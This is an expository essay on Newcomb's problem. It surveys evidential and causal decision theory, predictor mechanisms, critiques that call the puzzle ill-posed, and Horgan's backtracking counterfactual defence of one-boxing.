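# Arguments for one-boxing within causal and counterfactual decision theory before 2017

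## What is Newcomb's problem, and why does causal decision theory take both boxes?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent faces two boxes, which a reliable predictor has already filled according to a forecast of what she will take. Since 1969 philosophers have used the problem to distinguish two accounts of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the value of an act depends on the outcomes the agent can expect given the news that she has done it, while under causal decision theory (CDT) it depends on what she can expect the act to bring about. Supporters of EDT generally take one box, and supporters of CDT generally take both. A smaller group of philosophers wanted a theory based on causes, or on conditionals about what would happen, that still recommends taking one box. Their arguments respond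 to the standard case for taking both.

### The boxes and the predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps the contents. Before she chooses, a predictor examines her and forecasts her choice. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it forecasts that she will one-box, and leaves the box empty if it forecasts that she will two-box. She knows all of this and knows that the predictor has a very good record.

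| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) spells out some conditions that usually go unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might influence the forecast. She plays once and cares only about the money. Neal also requires that nothing she knows about herself, including any leaning she notices while deliberating, changes her probability that the forecast is right given her choice. Without that last condition, she could often work out what is in the box before choosing, and the puzzle would disappear.

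William Newcomb invented the puzzle. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* describes him as a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him, recalls that Newcomb devised the puzzle to test his own ideas and would have taken one box, seeing no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick discussed it in his dissertation and in 1969 published the article that made it famous, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". He reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over which answer it is, and many on each side think the other side silly.

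### Two ways to do the sum

Let p be the probability that the predictor has foreseen the choice correctly, the same whichever choice it is. Someone who follows EDT weights each payoff by its probability given the act:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The threshold is so close to 0.5 because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one; if it were only ten times as large, as Neal notes, the threshold would be 0.55. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and he presumed that at 0.6 everyone would take both boxes, despite the formula. But Neal, a two-boxer, thinks many people would still one-box at 0.6.

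The causal sum starts from the fact that the money is already in the box or already absent. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is there. Her choice has no influence on this, so q is the same in both lines:

One-boxing: q × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000

The second line is larger by $1,000 for every value of q, so she does not need to estimate q. Philosophers call this dominance, meaning that one act does better than another in every state of the world that the acts do not affect.

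Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning requires states that are independent of the acts. Consider a student who reasons that studying wastes an evening whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying changes her chance of passing. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. With the chapter's utilities, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6. According to the chapter, the two theories disagree about what "independent" means. EDT requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while CDT requires them to be causally independent.

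*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) redraws the payoff table with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, so neither act dominates. These columns pass the evidential test, because p does not vary with the choice, but they fail the causal test, because the agent's choice makes the existing prediction right or wrong. Each theory therefore counts a different table as the proper one, and redrawing tables cannot settle which theory is correct.

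Causal decision theorists have a further argument that doesn't need a payoff table. Suppose the agent has a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants her to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent can follow this advice without hearing it, or even without having such a friend. Someone who follows EDT, oddly, would not want to know what the box contains. Once she knew, she would take both boxes, and expecting to do that is evidence that the opaque box is empty. By the textbook's calculation, she would therefore pay half the visible thousand to avoid finding out.

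One-boxers reply that they win more money. If the predictor is 95% reliable, people who take one box average $950,000 and people who take both average $51,000. Causal decision theorists attribute this gap to a set-up that rewards irrationality.

### Gibbard and Harper's formula

The causal sum above simply held q fixed. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a general rule that explains why one may do so, developing a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to David Lewis six years earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this history. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets their formula beside the evidential one, which comes from Richard Jeffrey. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible outcomes of an act A, and D measures how desirable each one is, then:

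Evidential: V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × D(Sᵢ)

Causal: U(A) = Σ P(A □→ Sᵢ) × D(Sᵢ)

The two lines differ only in the probabilities. P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability, which is how confident the agent would be of S on learning that she had done A. A □→ S in the second line is a counterfactual, the claim that S would come about if she were to do A, and P(A □→ S) is her confidence in that claim. On Stalnaker's account, the counterfactual is true when S holds in the nearest possible world in which she does A. A coin of unknown bias shows how the two probabilities can differ. If it lands heads, one should become more confident that the next toss will land heads, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

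Gibbard and Harper counted a state as causally independent of a choice between two acts when it would obtain under one act if and only if it would obtain under the other. They argued that the million meets this definition, because it would be in the opaque box if the agent took one box exactly when it would be there if she took both. The counterfactual probability of the million is then the same for both acts, and two-boxing has the higher expected utility whatever that probability is. This holds even if extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. Dorst assigns utilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101 to the four payoffs, which range from nothing to $1,001,000, and two-boxing still leads by 10 if the opaque box is empty and by 1 if it is full.

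Lewis and Brian Skyrms later wrote versions that build the causal facts into the states instead of using counterfactual probabilities, and these also recommend taking both boxes. But the counterfactual version shows most clearly which premise a one-boxer could reject. Its formula favours two-boxing only with the added premise that your choice would make no difference to whether the million is there. That premise depends on reading counterfactuals in a way that holds the past fixed. On a backtracking reading, which lets the past differ if the present were different, the same formula can favour one box.

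### The smoker's gene

The usual reason for rejecting EDT, even if it gives the more profitable answer in Newcomb's problem, is a medical case with a similar structure. Imagine that smoking does not cause cancer, but that one gene causes both cancer and the wish to smoke. Smokers get cancer more often, but only because they more often carry the gene.

A causal graph makes this precise. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to their direct effects. Here there are three variables, with one arrow from gene to smoking and another from gene to cancer. The gene is a common cause: it influences both of the others and so correlates them, though neither causes the other. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows how to write such a graph as a set of equations, one per variable, each computing its variable from its direct causes and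 some unexplained remainder. An intervention sets a variable from outside. One deletes the equation for smoking, puts in the chosen value by hand, and leaves every other equation alone. In the graph this cuts the arrow that runs into smoking, and only the effects of smoking can change. In this case cancer is not among them. (Sjölander's own version of the example also allows smoking to cause some cancer, which the standard case rules out.)

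Suppose that 500 people in 1,000 carry the gene, that all of them and nobody else will get cancer, and that 400 of the carriers smoke but only 100 of the others do. Then 80% of smokers will get cancer, compared with 20% of non-smokers. But if all 1,000 people were made to smoke, 500 would get cancer, and if nobody smoked, 500 still would. The difference between the two rates is useful to a life insurer, but nobody can use it to avoid the disease.

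The textbook chapter uses the same two rates and adds utilities: 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for both, and −10 for cancer without smoking. EDT values smoking at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining at 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so it recommends abstaining. Causal decision theory treats the chance of cancer as the same either way, so smoking comes out better by exactly 1. To most people the evidential advice looks wrong, because a person who abstains gives up a pleasure and only spares herself bad news, without lowering her risk. Nozick made the same point with a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of an inheritable disease that is associated with an inclination toward academic life. Nozick thought it would be wild for the son to give up an academic career he wants in order to make it less likely that he is that man's child.

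Defenders of EDT have a good reply. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, the smoker can notice that desire. The desire is then already evidence that she has the gene, and acting on it adds no further evidence. Her probability of cancer is the same whether she smokes or not, so EDT also lets her smoke. This reply depends on the gene always working through something she can detect in herself. If the gene also influences her final choice in a way that introspection misses, smoking is evidence again and EDT advises against it. The reply fails in Newcomb's problem because Neal's condition about self-knowledge stipulates that the chooser has no inner sign that would make the choice uninformative.

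Newcomb's problem has a causal graph of the same shape. The agent's earlier state, meaning whatever the predictor examined about her, has one arrow to the forecast and another to her choice. No arrow runs from the choice to the forecast, because the forecast came first. Two-boxing corresponds to smoking, and the empty box corresponds to cancer. Intervening on the choice cuts the arrow from the earlier state to the choice and leaves the forecast unchanged, so the causal decision theorist takes both boxes for the same reason she smokes in the smoking case.

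Anyone who thinks CDT is right about the gene but wrong about the boxes needs to find a difference between the two cases that the graph leaves out. Philosophers proposed several before 2017. Terry Horgan looked for one in how we should read the counterfactuals, Huw Price in what we mean by a cause, and Wolfgang Spohn in where the decision belongs in the graph. Justin Fisher and Christopher Meacham proposed theories that don't evaluate the single act on its own. Susan Hurley examined a kind of cooperative reasoning in which the agent asks what she should do as part of a group.

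Sjölander draws a fuller graph of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's decision theory is a variable, with arrows to her choice and to the forecast. Intervening on the theory gives a different result from intervening on the choice. If moving people from evidential to causal decision theory raised the probability of a two-boxing forecast by more than 0.001, the ratio of the smaller sum of money to the larger, they would end up poorer. A two-boxer can accept this calculation without changing her mind about the act, because it concerns which theory to instil in people. Functional decision theory, published in 2017, applies a similar idea to the choice itself, and the Alignment Forum's entry on *Newcomb's Problem* describes the wider family of theories to which it belongs. A decision function is the mapping from described situations to acts that an agent computes when deciding. Intervening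 on it means supposing that it gives a different output wherever anyone computes it, including in the predictor's forecast.

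## Does the right choice depend on how the predictor works?

The causal argument for taking both boxes assumes that the agent's choice does not influence what the opaque box holds. Whether that is true depends on the predictor's method, which the original story doesn't explain. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) suggests only that the predictor could come from another planet with advanced science. From 1972 onward, several writers argued that the method matters. Some thought the right choice changes with the method, while others concluded that the problem has no answer or is really two problems.

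### Early replies

"Newcomb's Paradox Revisited" (1972), by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel and the philosopher Avishai Margalit, was one of the first responses. It recommended taking one box without claiming that the choice causes the forecast. They argued that, given the predictor's record, the player can do no better than to act as if it did. A two-boxer agrees that the record is good evidence about what she will win, but she sees no reason to act on a causal link that she believes is absent. The advice is more persuasive for a player who is not certain that the link is absent.

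Readers of *Scientific American* sent more than 650 pages of letters after the magazine covered the problem in 1973, and Gardner printed Nozick's reply to them the following year. Readers favoured one box in 89 of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the problem, and both boxes in 37. In the other 22, they called the conditions impossible or inconsistent (13 letters), recommended some form of cheating (five), or said that no such predictor could exist (four).

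Some readers wrote that their choice would depend on when the predictor made its forecast. If it came after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that the predictor could detect this, and a few hoped to switch to both boxes at the last minute. If it came before they had heard of the problem, they would take both. Nozick thought those who hoped to switch underestimated the predictor. But the readers were right that timing matters to a causal decision theorist. She can agree that a person should resolve to one-box while her thinking can still influence the forecast.

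Robert Heppe, a reader from Virginia, wrote that the game is equivalent to one in which the player moves first and openly. If so, one-boxing would be the obvious choice. Nozick replied that anyone who offers an equivalent case must also explain why the original seems less clear, without giving a reason to choose differently in the two cases. Heppe's comparison has trouble meeting this requirement, because an open first move influences the payout, while a choice made after the forecast apparently does not. Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist, questioned whether the box has definite contents before anyone opens it, by analogy with an electron passing through two slits. Nozick asked him to imagine that the far side of the box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week. This did not seem to Nozick to change the decision problem.

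Other readers thought that such a predictor might force us to accept backward causation. Newcomb believed that a variant of the problem posed a special difficulty for them. In it, the predictor writes down a whole number, and the player wins the million only if that number is prime. A choice surely can't determine whether a given number is prime. Nozick answered that believers in backward causation can accept this, because they think the choice affects which number the predictor wrote.

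### What 95% accuracy leaves open

Many versions of Newcomb's problem describe the predictor by a single success rate, but an evidential decision theorist needs the probability of each forecast given each choice. Levi (1978) objected in *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975, that the success rate does not determine these probabilities.

Suppose that 1,000 people have played, that 950 of them took both boxes, and that the predictor forecast "both" every time:

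| | Forecast "one box" | Forecast "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 0 | 50 |
| Took both boxes | 0 | 950 |

The predictor was right 95% of the time without knowing anything about any particular player, because it predicted that everyone would take both boxes. All 50 one-boxers got nothing, and each two-boxer got $1,000. Someone who considers herself a typical next player should therefore take both boxes, even if she calculates expected value evidentially. One-boxers often cite average payoffs of $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both, but those averages require a predictor that is right for 95% of the people who take one box and 95% of those who take both.

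Let a be the probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, and b the probability that it is there given that she takes both. The evidential value of taking one box is a × $1,000,000, and that of taking both is b × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so EDT recommends one box when a − b is greater than 0.001. In the table, a and b are both zero.

Schmidtz and Wright report a related point of Levi's. "Right 90% of the time" could naturally mean that 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to one-box do so, and likewise for two-boxing. This gives the probability of a choice given a forecast, but the evidential calculation uses the probability of a forecast given a choice. Suppose the predictor forecasts "one box" for 10 of 1,000 players and is right about 9 of them, and forecasts "both" for the other 990 and is right about 891. Then 108 people take one box, and only 9 of them, about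 8%, get the million. EDT still recommends one box, because only one of the 892 two-boxers gets the million. With these 90% rates, EDT would recommend two-boxing only if the predictor forecast "one box" for fewer than about one player in 8,900.

Levi's objection is correct, but an author can meet it by stating both probabilities, as Schmidtz and Wright do. Nozick's original wording is more vulnerable to the objection because he makes the reader almost certain that the forecast of her own choice will be correct. A reader who is almost certain to take both boxes could be just as confident in a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing.

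### Mackie's seers

A player who knows both probabilities may still wonder why they hold. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie took up this question in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), where he called the predictor "the seer" and reduced the hidden prize to $10,000. He distinguished many ways a seer could have built up its record. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's Problem* lists them with his verdicts, roughly as follows.

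| How the seer succeeds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It always puts the money in, and a hidden trapdoor removes it if the player goes for both boxes | One box |
| The choice causes the earlier forecast | One box |
| It learns from the player's behaviour in previous rounds | One box |
| It reads character infallibly, but the player could shape her character beforehand | One box |
| It reads character, but the player can systematically fool it | Look like a one-boxer, then take both |
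| It hypnotises every player into making the choice it expects | Both would be better, but the player is not free to choose |
| It has an infallible psychology, and the player's character is already settled | Advice is pointless |
| It has been extremely lucky | Both boxes |
| It uses hypnosis that a player can occasionally resist | Both boxes |
| It uses a very good psychology that a player can occasionally fool | Both boxes |

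Many of these cases don't help us choose between causal and evidential decision theory, because both recommend the same choice. If there is a trapdoor, causal decision theorists take one box, because their choice determines whether the money stays. They also take one box if there is backward causation, or if the seer learns and the player cares about later rounds. If the seer has merely been lucky, its record is no evidence about its next forecast, so evidential decision theorists who knew this would take both boxes.

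Causal and evidential decision theory disagree when the seer bases the prediction on something about the player that also influences what she does but still leaves her a real choice. Mackie considered a seer who relies on psychology and whom players can occasionally fool. He recommended taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does, although according to the article this is much harder when the money is there, because whatever led the seer to put it there also inclines the player towards one box. An evidential decision theorist would reply that one-boxing is still excellent evidence of the million. A detailed account of how the seer predicts doesn't by itself show that Mackie is right.

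The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that any plausible account of successful prediction must include a common cause of both the act and the forecast. He thought inductive reasoning presupposes that a strong correlation has a causal explanation, and he could think of no other explanation of that kind. If Eells was right, the missing mechanism is less of a problem than it looks, because ruling out cheating, backward causation and luck more or less specifies it. Wolfgang Spohn later treated the decision itself as the common cause.

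### Is the problem ill-formed?

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that no added detail can make Newcomb's problem intelligible. A player who doesn't think that the contents depend on a forecast should obviously take both boxes, so the problem requires her to believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take. They ask in which circumstances she is supposed to take them. The answer is those in which she believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take, which repeats the phrase that needed explaining. Each attempt to spell it out produces a longer description with the same gap. One could stop the regress by letting the phrase mean "both boxes", but then she would believe that the opaque box is empty, and taking both would be trivially right. They conclude that a full description would be infinitely long, so nobody could understand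 it.

They consider the objection that a player only needs to accept certain conditional probabilities, which can be stated without mentioning prediction. They reply that the probability of getting the million given one-boxing is undefined if one-boxing has probability zero. A rational player gives it probability zero unless she already accepts those conditional probabilities, so the objection doesn't remove the circularity. They also accept that their argument makes a prisoner's dilemma played only once incomprehensible.

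This argument seems to prove too much. A forecast can be about an event without containing a description of everything the people involved believe. The predictor can forecast what a woman will pick up from a table at noon tomorrow, and she can believe that it has done so. She may also believe that her belief influenced the forecast, without having to write out an infinite sentence. Maitzen and Wilson reject "those circumstances" as an answer to their question because it does not specify the circumstances. But people regularly use such phrases to refer to situations they could not describe completely.

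Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, agrees that there is no right choice but thinks the problem is perfectly intelligible. He compares it to the liar paradox, "This sentence is false." He argues that the player chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts, and the predictor predicts whatever the player chooses, so she chooses the opposite of what she chooses, which is a contradiction. In his view, the player is playing against herself, and the predictor only disguises this. He objects to writers such as Eells who look for a plausible mechanism for the predictions, because he thinks they replace the puzzle with an easier one.

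But a two-boxer does not have to choose the opposite of what the predictor expects. Nozick had already made this point to readers who thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. A two-boxer expects the forecast to be right, expects to leave with $1,000, and still thinks taking both boxes is best. The contradiction also needs a predictor that can't be wrong, but the predictor in Slezak's own version is right 95% of the time. He also proposes a laboratory version, in which scalp electrodes pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a conscious decision and a computer fills the box accordingly. The apparatus would have to tell the two choices apart. If it could, it would be an ordinary causal mechanism of the kind he says the story excludes.

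Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the story mixes up two games. They use two variables, the player's choice y and the predictor's forecast g. One can write the joint probability of the two in either of these ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

They name a player for each equation. "Fearful" uses the upper one, in which the predictor sets P(g | y), the probability of each forecast given her choice, and she sets P(y). If the predictor is perfect, she should take one box and receive $1,000,000. "Realist" uses the lower one, in which the predictor sets P(g) and she sets P(y | g), which must be the same for every g because she does not know the forecast. She should take both boxes, since this adds $1,000 whatever P(g) is.

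Wolpert and Benford prove that the games can't be combined. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, and the player decides to take both boxes with probability 0.5. Then she takes both boxes 90% of the time when the forecast was "both" but only 10% of the time when it was "one box". Her behaviour varies with the forecast, so she is not free in the way that Realist supposes. The same conflict arises for any predictor that does better than chance, unless the player is certain to take one box or certain to take both. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the question is "not properly posed" until someone specifies the game, after which it has a unique answer. The proof works just as well if the forecast comes after the choice.

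The proof is sound, but I doubt that it settles much, because the two games restate the original disagreement. In Fearful's game, P(g | y) stays fixed as the player varies her choice, as an evidential decision theorist assumes. In Realist's game, P(g) stays fixed, as a causal decision theorist assumes. Wolpert and Benford say that they can resolve the paradox without any notion of causality, but the usual reason for preferring Realist's game is causal, namely that the forecast came first. They concede in a footnote that, in the language of causal graphs, the choice influences the forecast in Fearful's game, and that this fits a game in which the player moves first. Their two-variable model also leaves out the player's earlier state, which influences both the choice and the forecast in the standard causal graph.

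### Choosing without knowing the mechanism

When people have to choose without knowing how things work, the usual advice is to weigh the possibilities, and Schmidtz and Wright apply this to the boxes. A player who knows that her choice has no influence on the contents should take both, but one who can't rule out an influence has reason to take only the opaque box. Phyllis McKay argued in 2004 that the predictor's extraordinary record should raise this doubt, because it suggests cleverly arranged cheating. Slezak objects that this changes the story. But the player has to rely on her own beliefs about the set-up, and the predictor's record is evidence about it.

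A causal decision theorist can put a number on the doubt. Let w be her probability that the choice influences the contents, by a trapdoor or in some other way, and suppose that in this case the contents match her choice with probability r. Taking one box then raises the chance of the million from 1 − r to r. If there is no influence, it does nothing for her chances. Either way she gives up $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when:

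w × (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

With a trapdoor that always works, r is 1, and she should take one box if w is more than one in a thousand. With Mackie's $10,000 prize instead of the million, w would have to be more than one in ten.

This calculation assumes that w stays the same while she deliberates. Nick Bostrom's meta-Newcomb problem (2001), which *Newcomb's Problem* describes, removes that assumption. The player doesn't know whether the predictor has already filled the box or will do so after she chooses. A second reliable predictor has announced that she will either take both boxes before the first predictor acts or take one box after it has acted. If she leans towards taking both boxes, she should expect her choice to influence the contents, which is a reason to take one. If she leans towards taking one, she should expect the contents to be settled already, which is a reason to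 take both.

In the ordinary problem the weights are more stable. Suppose she considers three mechanisms, and that her choice is not evidence about which of them is at work:

| Mechanism | Weight | Chance of the million if she takes one box | Chance if she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trapdoor that always works | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| A reading of her character, 90% accurate for each choice | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
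| A forecast of "both" for everyone | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

One box is worth $820,000 on the evidential sum, and both are worth $91,000. One box is also ahead on the causal sum, by $9,000, because the trapdoor contributes 0.01 × $1,000,000 and she leaves $1,000 behind. The two theories therefore agree, though for different reasons. If she lowers the weight of the trapdoor to 0.0005 and adds the difference to the character reading, the evidential answer stays the same, but taking both boxes is now ahead by $500 on the causal sum. If she is certain that there is no trapdoor or anything like it, taking both is ahead by the full $1,000 on the causal sum, however she divides her confidence between the other two mechanisms.

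## Should the counterfactuals be read so that the prediction changes with the choice?

Even a player who is certain there is no trapdoor can reject the two-boxer's premise that her choice would make no difference to whether the million is there. The American philosopher Terence Horgan rejected it in 1981, using an account of counterfactuals by David Lewis, who was himself a two-boxer.

### Two ways to find the nearest world

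Like Stalnaker, Lewis judged a counterfactual by the nearest possible worlds where its first half is true, meaning those most similar to the actual world. In "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow", Lewis (1979) accepted that this leaves counterfactuals vague, because context has to determine which similarities matter. For example, we can say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we hold fixed the weapons of the Korean War or those that Caesar knew, but we can't say both at once.

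Lewis also discussed two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still angry, so it seems he would refuse if Jim asked him for help today. But Jim is proud and would never ask so soon after a quarrel. One could therefore argue that if he asked today, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Inferring a different past from a different present in this way is called backtracking. Lewis allowed that some contexts invite it, but thought we ordinarily hold the past fixed and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride.

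On this standard reading, the nearest world where Jim asks has the same past as ours until shortly before he does so. Then something small happens that our laws of nature rule out, perhaps a few extra neurons firing, and he asks. Lewis thought a world with a tiny breach of our laws was closer to ours than one whose past differs all the way back.

Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem is going to take both boxes, and the predictor has foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. On the standard reading, the opaque box is also empty in the nearest world where she takes only that box, so she would get nothing. On a backtracking reading, in the nearest such world she was already inclined to take one box when the predictor examined her, so she would get the million.

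Both readings fit Gibbard and Harper's formula. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in Dorst's version, and the player's confidence in the backtracking counterfactuals matches that record. On the standard reading, her confidence that the million would be there is the same number, q, for both acts.

| Reading | Million if she took one box | Million if she took both | Value of one box | Value of both |
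|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | q | q | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Backtracking | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

EDT also gives the figures in the lower row. Horgan could therefore accept the causal decision theorist's formula and still recommend one box, if he could justify the backtracking reading.

### Horgan's case for backtracking

Horgan's argument in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981) can be set out in six steps. It is clearest in what he calls the limit case, where the player is completely certain that the forecast is right.

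1. She should choose the act that would have the better outcome.
2. What would come of an act is what comes of it in the nearest worlds where she performs it, and context determines which worlds count as nearest.
3. She is certain that the forecast matches her act, and this certainty doesn't rest on any evidence about which act it will be.
4. When she is deciding what to do, the nearest worlds are those that preserve this match, even if their past is different.
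5. So if she took one box she would get $1,000,000, and if she took both she would get $1,000.
6. So she should take one box.

A two-boxer can accept the first three steps but will reject step 4. Horgan agreed that the contents of the box do not depend causally on the chooser's act. But he held that they depend on it in another way, because her act logically settles what is in the box, given that the forecast is right. He considered this kind of dependence at least as important as the causal kind, and thought it clearly takes precedence in the limit case.

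In the limit case, the player is certain that she will not get $1,001,000 or $0. Yet on the standard reading, she compares her $1,000 with $0 if she is going to take both boxes, and her $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 if she is going to take one. The backtracking reading is appealing because she instead compares $1,000 with $1,000,000, the two outcomes she thinks might really happen.

The same test gives a sensible result for Jim, who remembers the quarrel. He knows it happened, so he shouldn't choose as if asking for help would put him in a world where it didn't. The player has no such memory of the predictor filling the box. Step 4 is therefore more than wishful thinking, since it allows backtracking only to pasts that the chooser can't rule out.

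Dorst tried to show that the predictor's reliability is enough to establish step 5, without any special assumption about context. He argued that a player who is confident that the predictor will be right about her must also think that it is right in the great majority of nearby possible worlds. If it is right in all of them, the million is there in the nearest world where she takes one box but not in the nearest world where she takes both. With his utilities, one-boxing is then worth 100 and two-boxing is worth 10.

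This result depends on which worlds count as nearby. Dorst explains the predictor's success by supposing that it calculates the agent's choice from deterministic laws and earlier facts. But on Lewis's account, the nearest world where she chooses differently contains a small violation of those laws after the prediction, which the calculation would not have foreseen. A predictor could be right in every world where the laws hold and still be wrong in that one. Dorst's assumption therefore already favours backtracking, although he is right that many people would naturally describe the predictor this way.

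Dorst infers that counterfactuals can reflect connections that aren't causal, and he does not conclude that the choice causes the million to be there. His example is a woman who could go to the zoo today. If she went, it would be true that a year ago she was one year away from visiting the zoo, and if she stayed at home it would be false. By Gibbard and Harper's definition, this fact about last year would causally depend on what she does today, which is absurd. Followers of Gibbard and Harper must either accept a theory much closer to EDT or stop defining causal decision theory by counterfactuals.

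### Stalemate

A one-boxer needs a reason for the player to hold fixed the match between prediction and choice rather than the contents of the box. She might say that people who reason by backtracking do better. But "she would do better if she reasoned by backtracking" is itself a counterfactual, and on the standard reading it is false of someone already standing in front of the boxes, so this answer assumes the backtracking reading. A two-boxer who answers that the money is already there or not has likewise assumed that the past should stay fixed. John Martin Fischer has claimed that a two-boxer can even accept the backtracking counterfactuals and keep the dominance argument, though Carlson (1998) disputes this in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*.

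In "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate" (1985), Horgan asked whether the notion of power could settle the matter. The blog essay *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes his two arguments. According to the argument for two-boxing, if the million is there, the player has the power to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. If it isn't, she has the power to get $1,000 by taking both or nothing by taking one. Either way, she gets the better outcome within her power by taking both.

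The argument for one-boxing starts from the agent's certainty that the prediction is right, which she has without knowing what she will do. She therefore lacks the power to make the prediction wrong. But she has the power to take one box and the power to take both. So she has the power to take one and get the million, and the power to take both and get $1,000, but she lacks the power to bring about either of the other two outcomes.

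Each argument uses "power" in a sense that the other side would reject. Two-boxers count an outcome as within the chooser's power if she can reach it from the actual past, while one-boxers also require it to be consistent with the forecast being right. The disagreement about power therefore repeats the disagreement about counterfactuals, and Horgan saw no way to avoid a stalemate.

Horgan offered a case meant to make the one-boxer's notion of power more vivid. A hungry prisoner is to be executed tomorrow. The visible box holds a delicious meal. If the predictor foresaw that he would take only the opaque box, that box holds a note that will free him. The prisoner is certain that the forecast is right. Horgan guessed that most two-boxers would reluctantly leave the meal.

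I suspect they would, but the guess is weak evidence for backtracking. A real prisoner would find it hard to rule out every way his choice might influence the note. If he valued his life a million times as much as the meal, a causal decision theorist would tell him to take one box once he thought the chance of a trapdoor that always works was more than one in a million. Someone who shares Horgan's intuition may be responding to that doubt, which the story excludes. thiagovscoelho objects more bluntly that raising the stakes makes a choice frightening without making it rational.

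### What Horgan changed later

Horgan's third essay on the problem, "Newcomb's Problem Revisited", appears with the two earlier ones in *Essays on paradoxes* (Horgan 2017). Here he used no counterfactuals and relied instead on what he called act-independent knowledge, meaning knowledge that does not depend on any evidence the chooser might have about which act she will perform. In the limit case she knows in this way that she will act as predicted, and in the ordinary case that this is extremely probable. Horgan thought that this permits her to disregard outcomes in which the forecast fails, but he could not show that rationality requires it.

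Horgan's verdict also changed. His earlier verdict was a stalemate, in which one side might still be right but unable to prove it. In the later essay he called the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", meaning that maximising expected utility and respecting dominance are both part of what we mean by practical rationality, and that they conflict here. On this view, no better account of counterfactuals would remove the conflict. Horgan would still take one box. He expected to regret either choice, but he would rather regret losing $1,000 than regret being the kind of person for whom the predictor leaves the box empty.

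thiagovscoelho denies that act-independent knowledge of a match is possible. To know that she will act as predicted, he argues, a player must infer it from what the predictor forecast and what she will do, and the latter is knowledge about her act. This can't be right in general. I can know that a carbon copy matches a letter without having read either of them.

He also considers the case where she knows of a mechanism linking the forecast to the act. He argues that if it fixes her act regardless of her deliberation, she has no decision to make, and if it leaves her deliberation effective, she can't be sure that the forecast matches the act. But a predictor could foresee how she will deliberate. Her deliberation would then produce the act, and the forecast would still match it. His objection does show that her knowledge of the match needs some explanation, which Horgan's definition alone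 doesn't provide.

### The smoker's gene again

If backtracking is right in Newcomb's problem, it may also be right for the smoker, with bad results. On a backtracking reading, she would probably have the gene if she smoked and probably lack it if she abstained. With the earlier figures (80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers carry the gene), the formula gives the same values as EDT, so on Horgan's reading she should give up a harmless pleasure.

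Horgan could resist by requiring near-certainty for backtracking, since his arguments are strongest in the limit case. An 80% correlation would then be too weak. But this requirement would also exclude a predictor that is right 80% of the time, even though one-boxing would be worth $800,000 on the backtracking reading and two-boxing $201,000. It also would not help with a gene that all smokers and no non-smokers carry.

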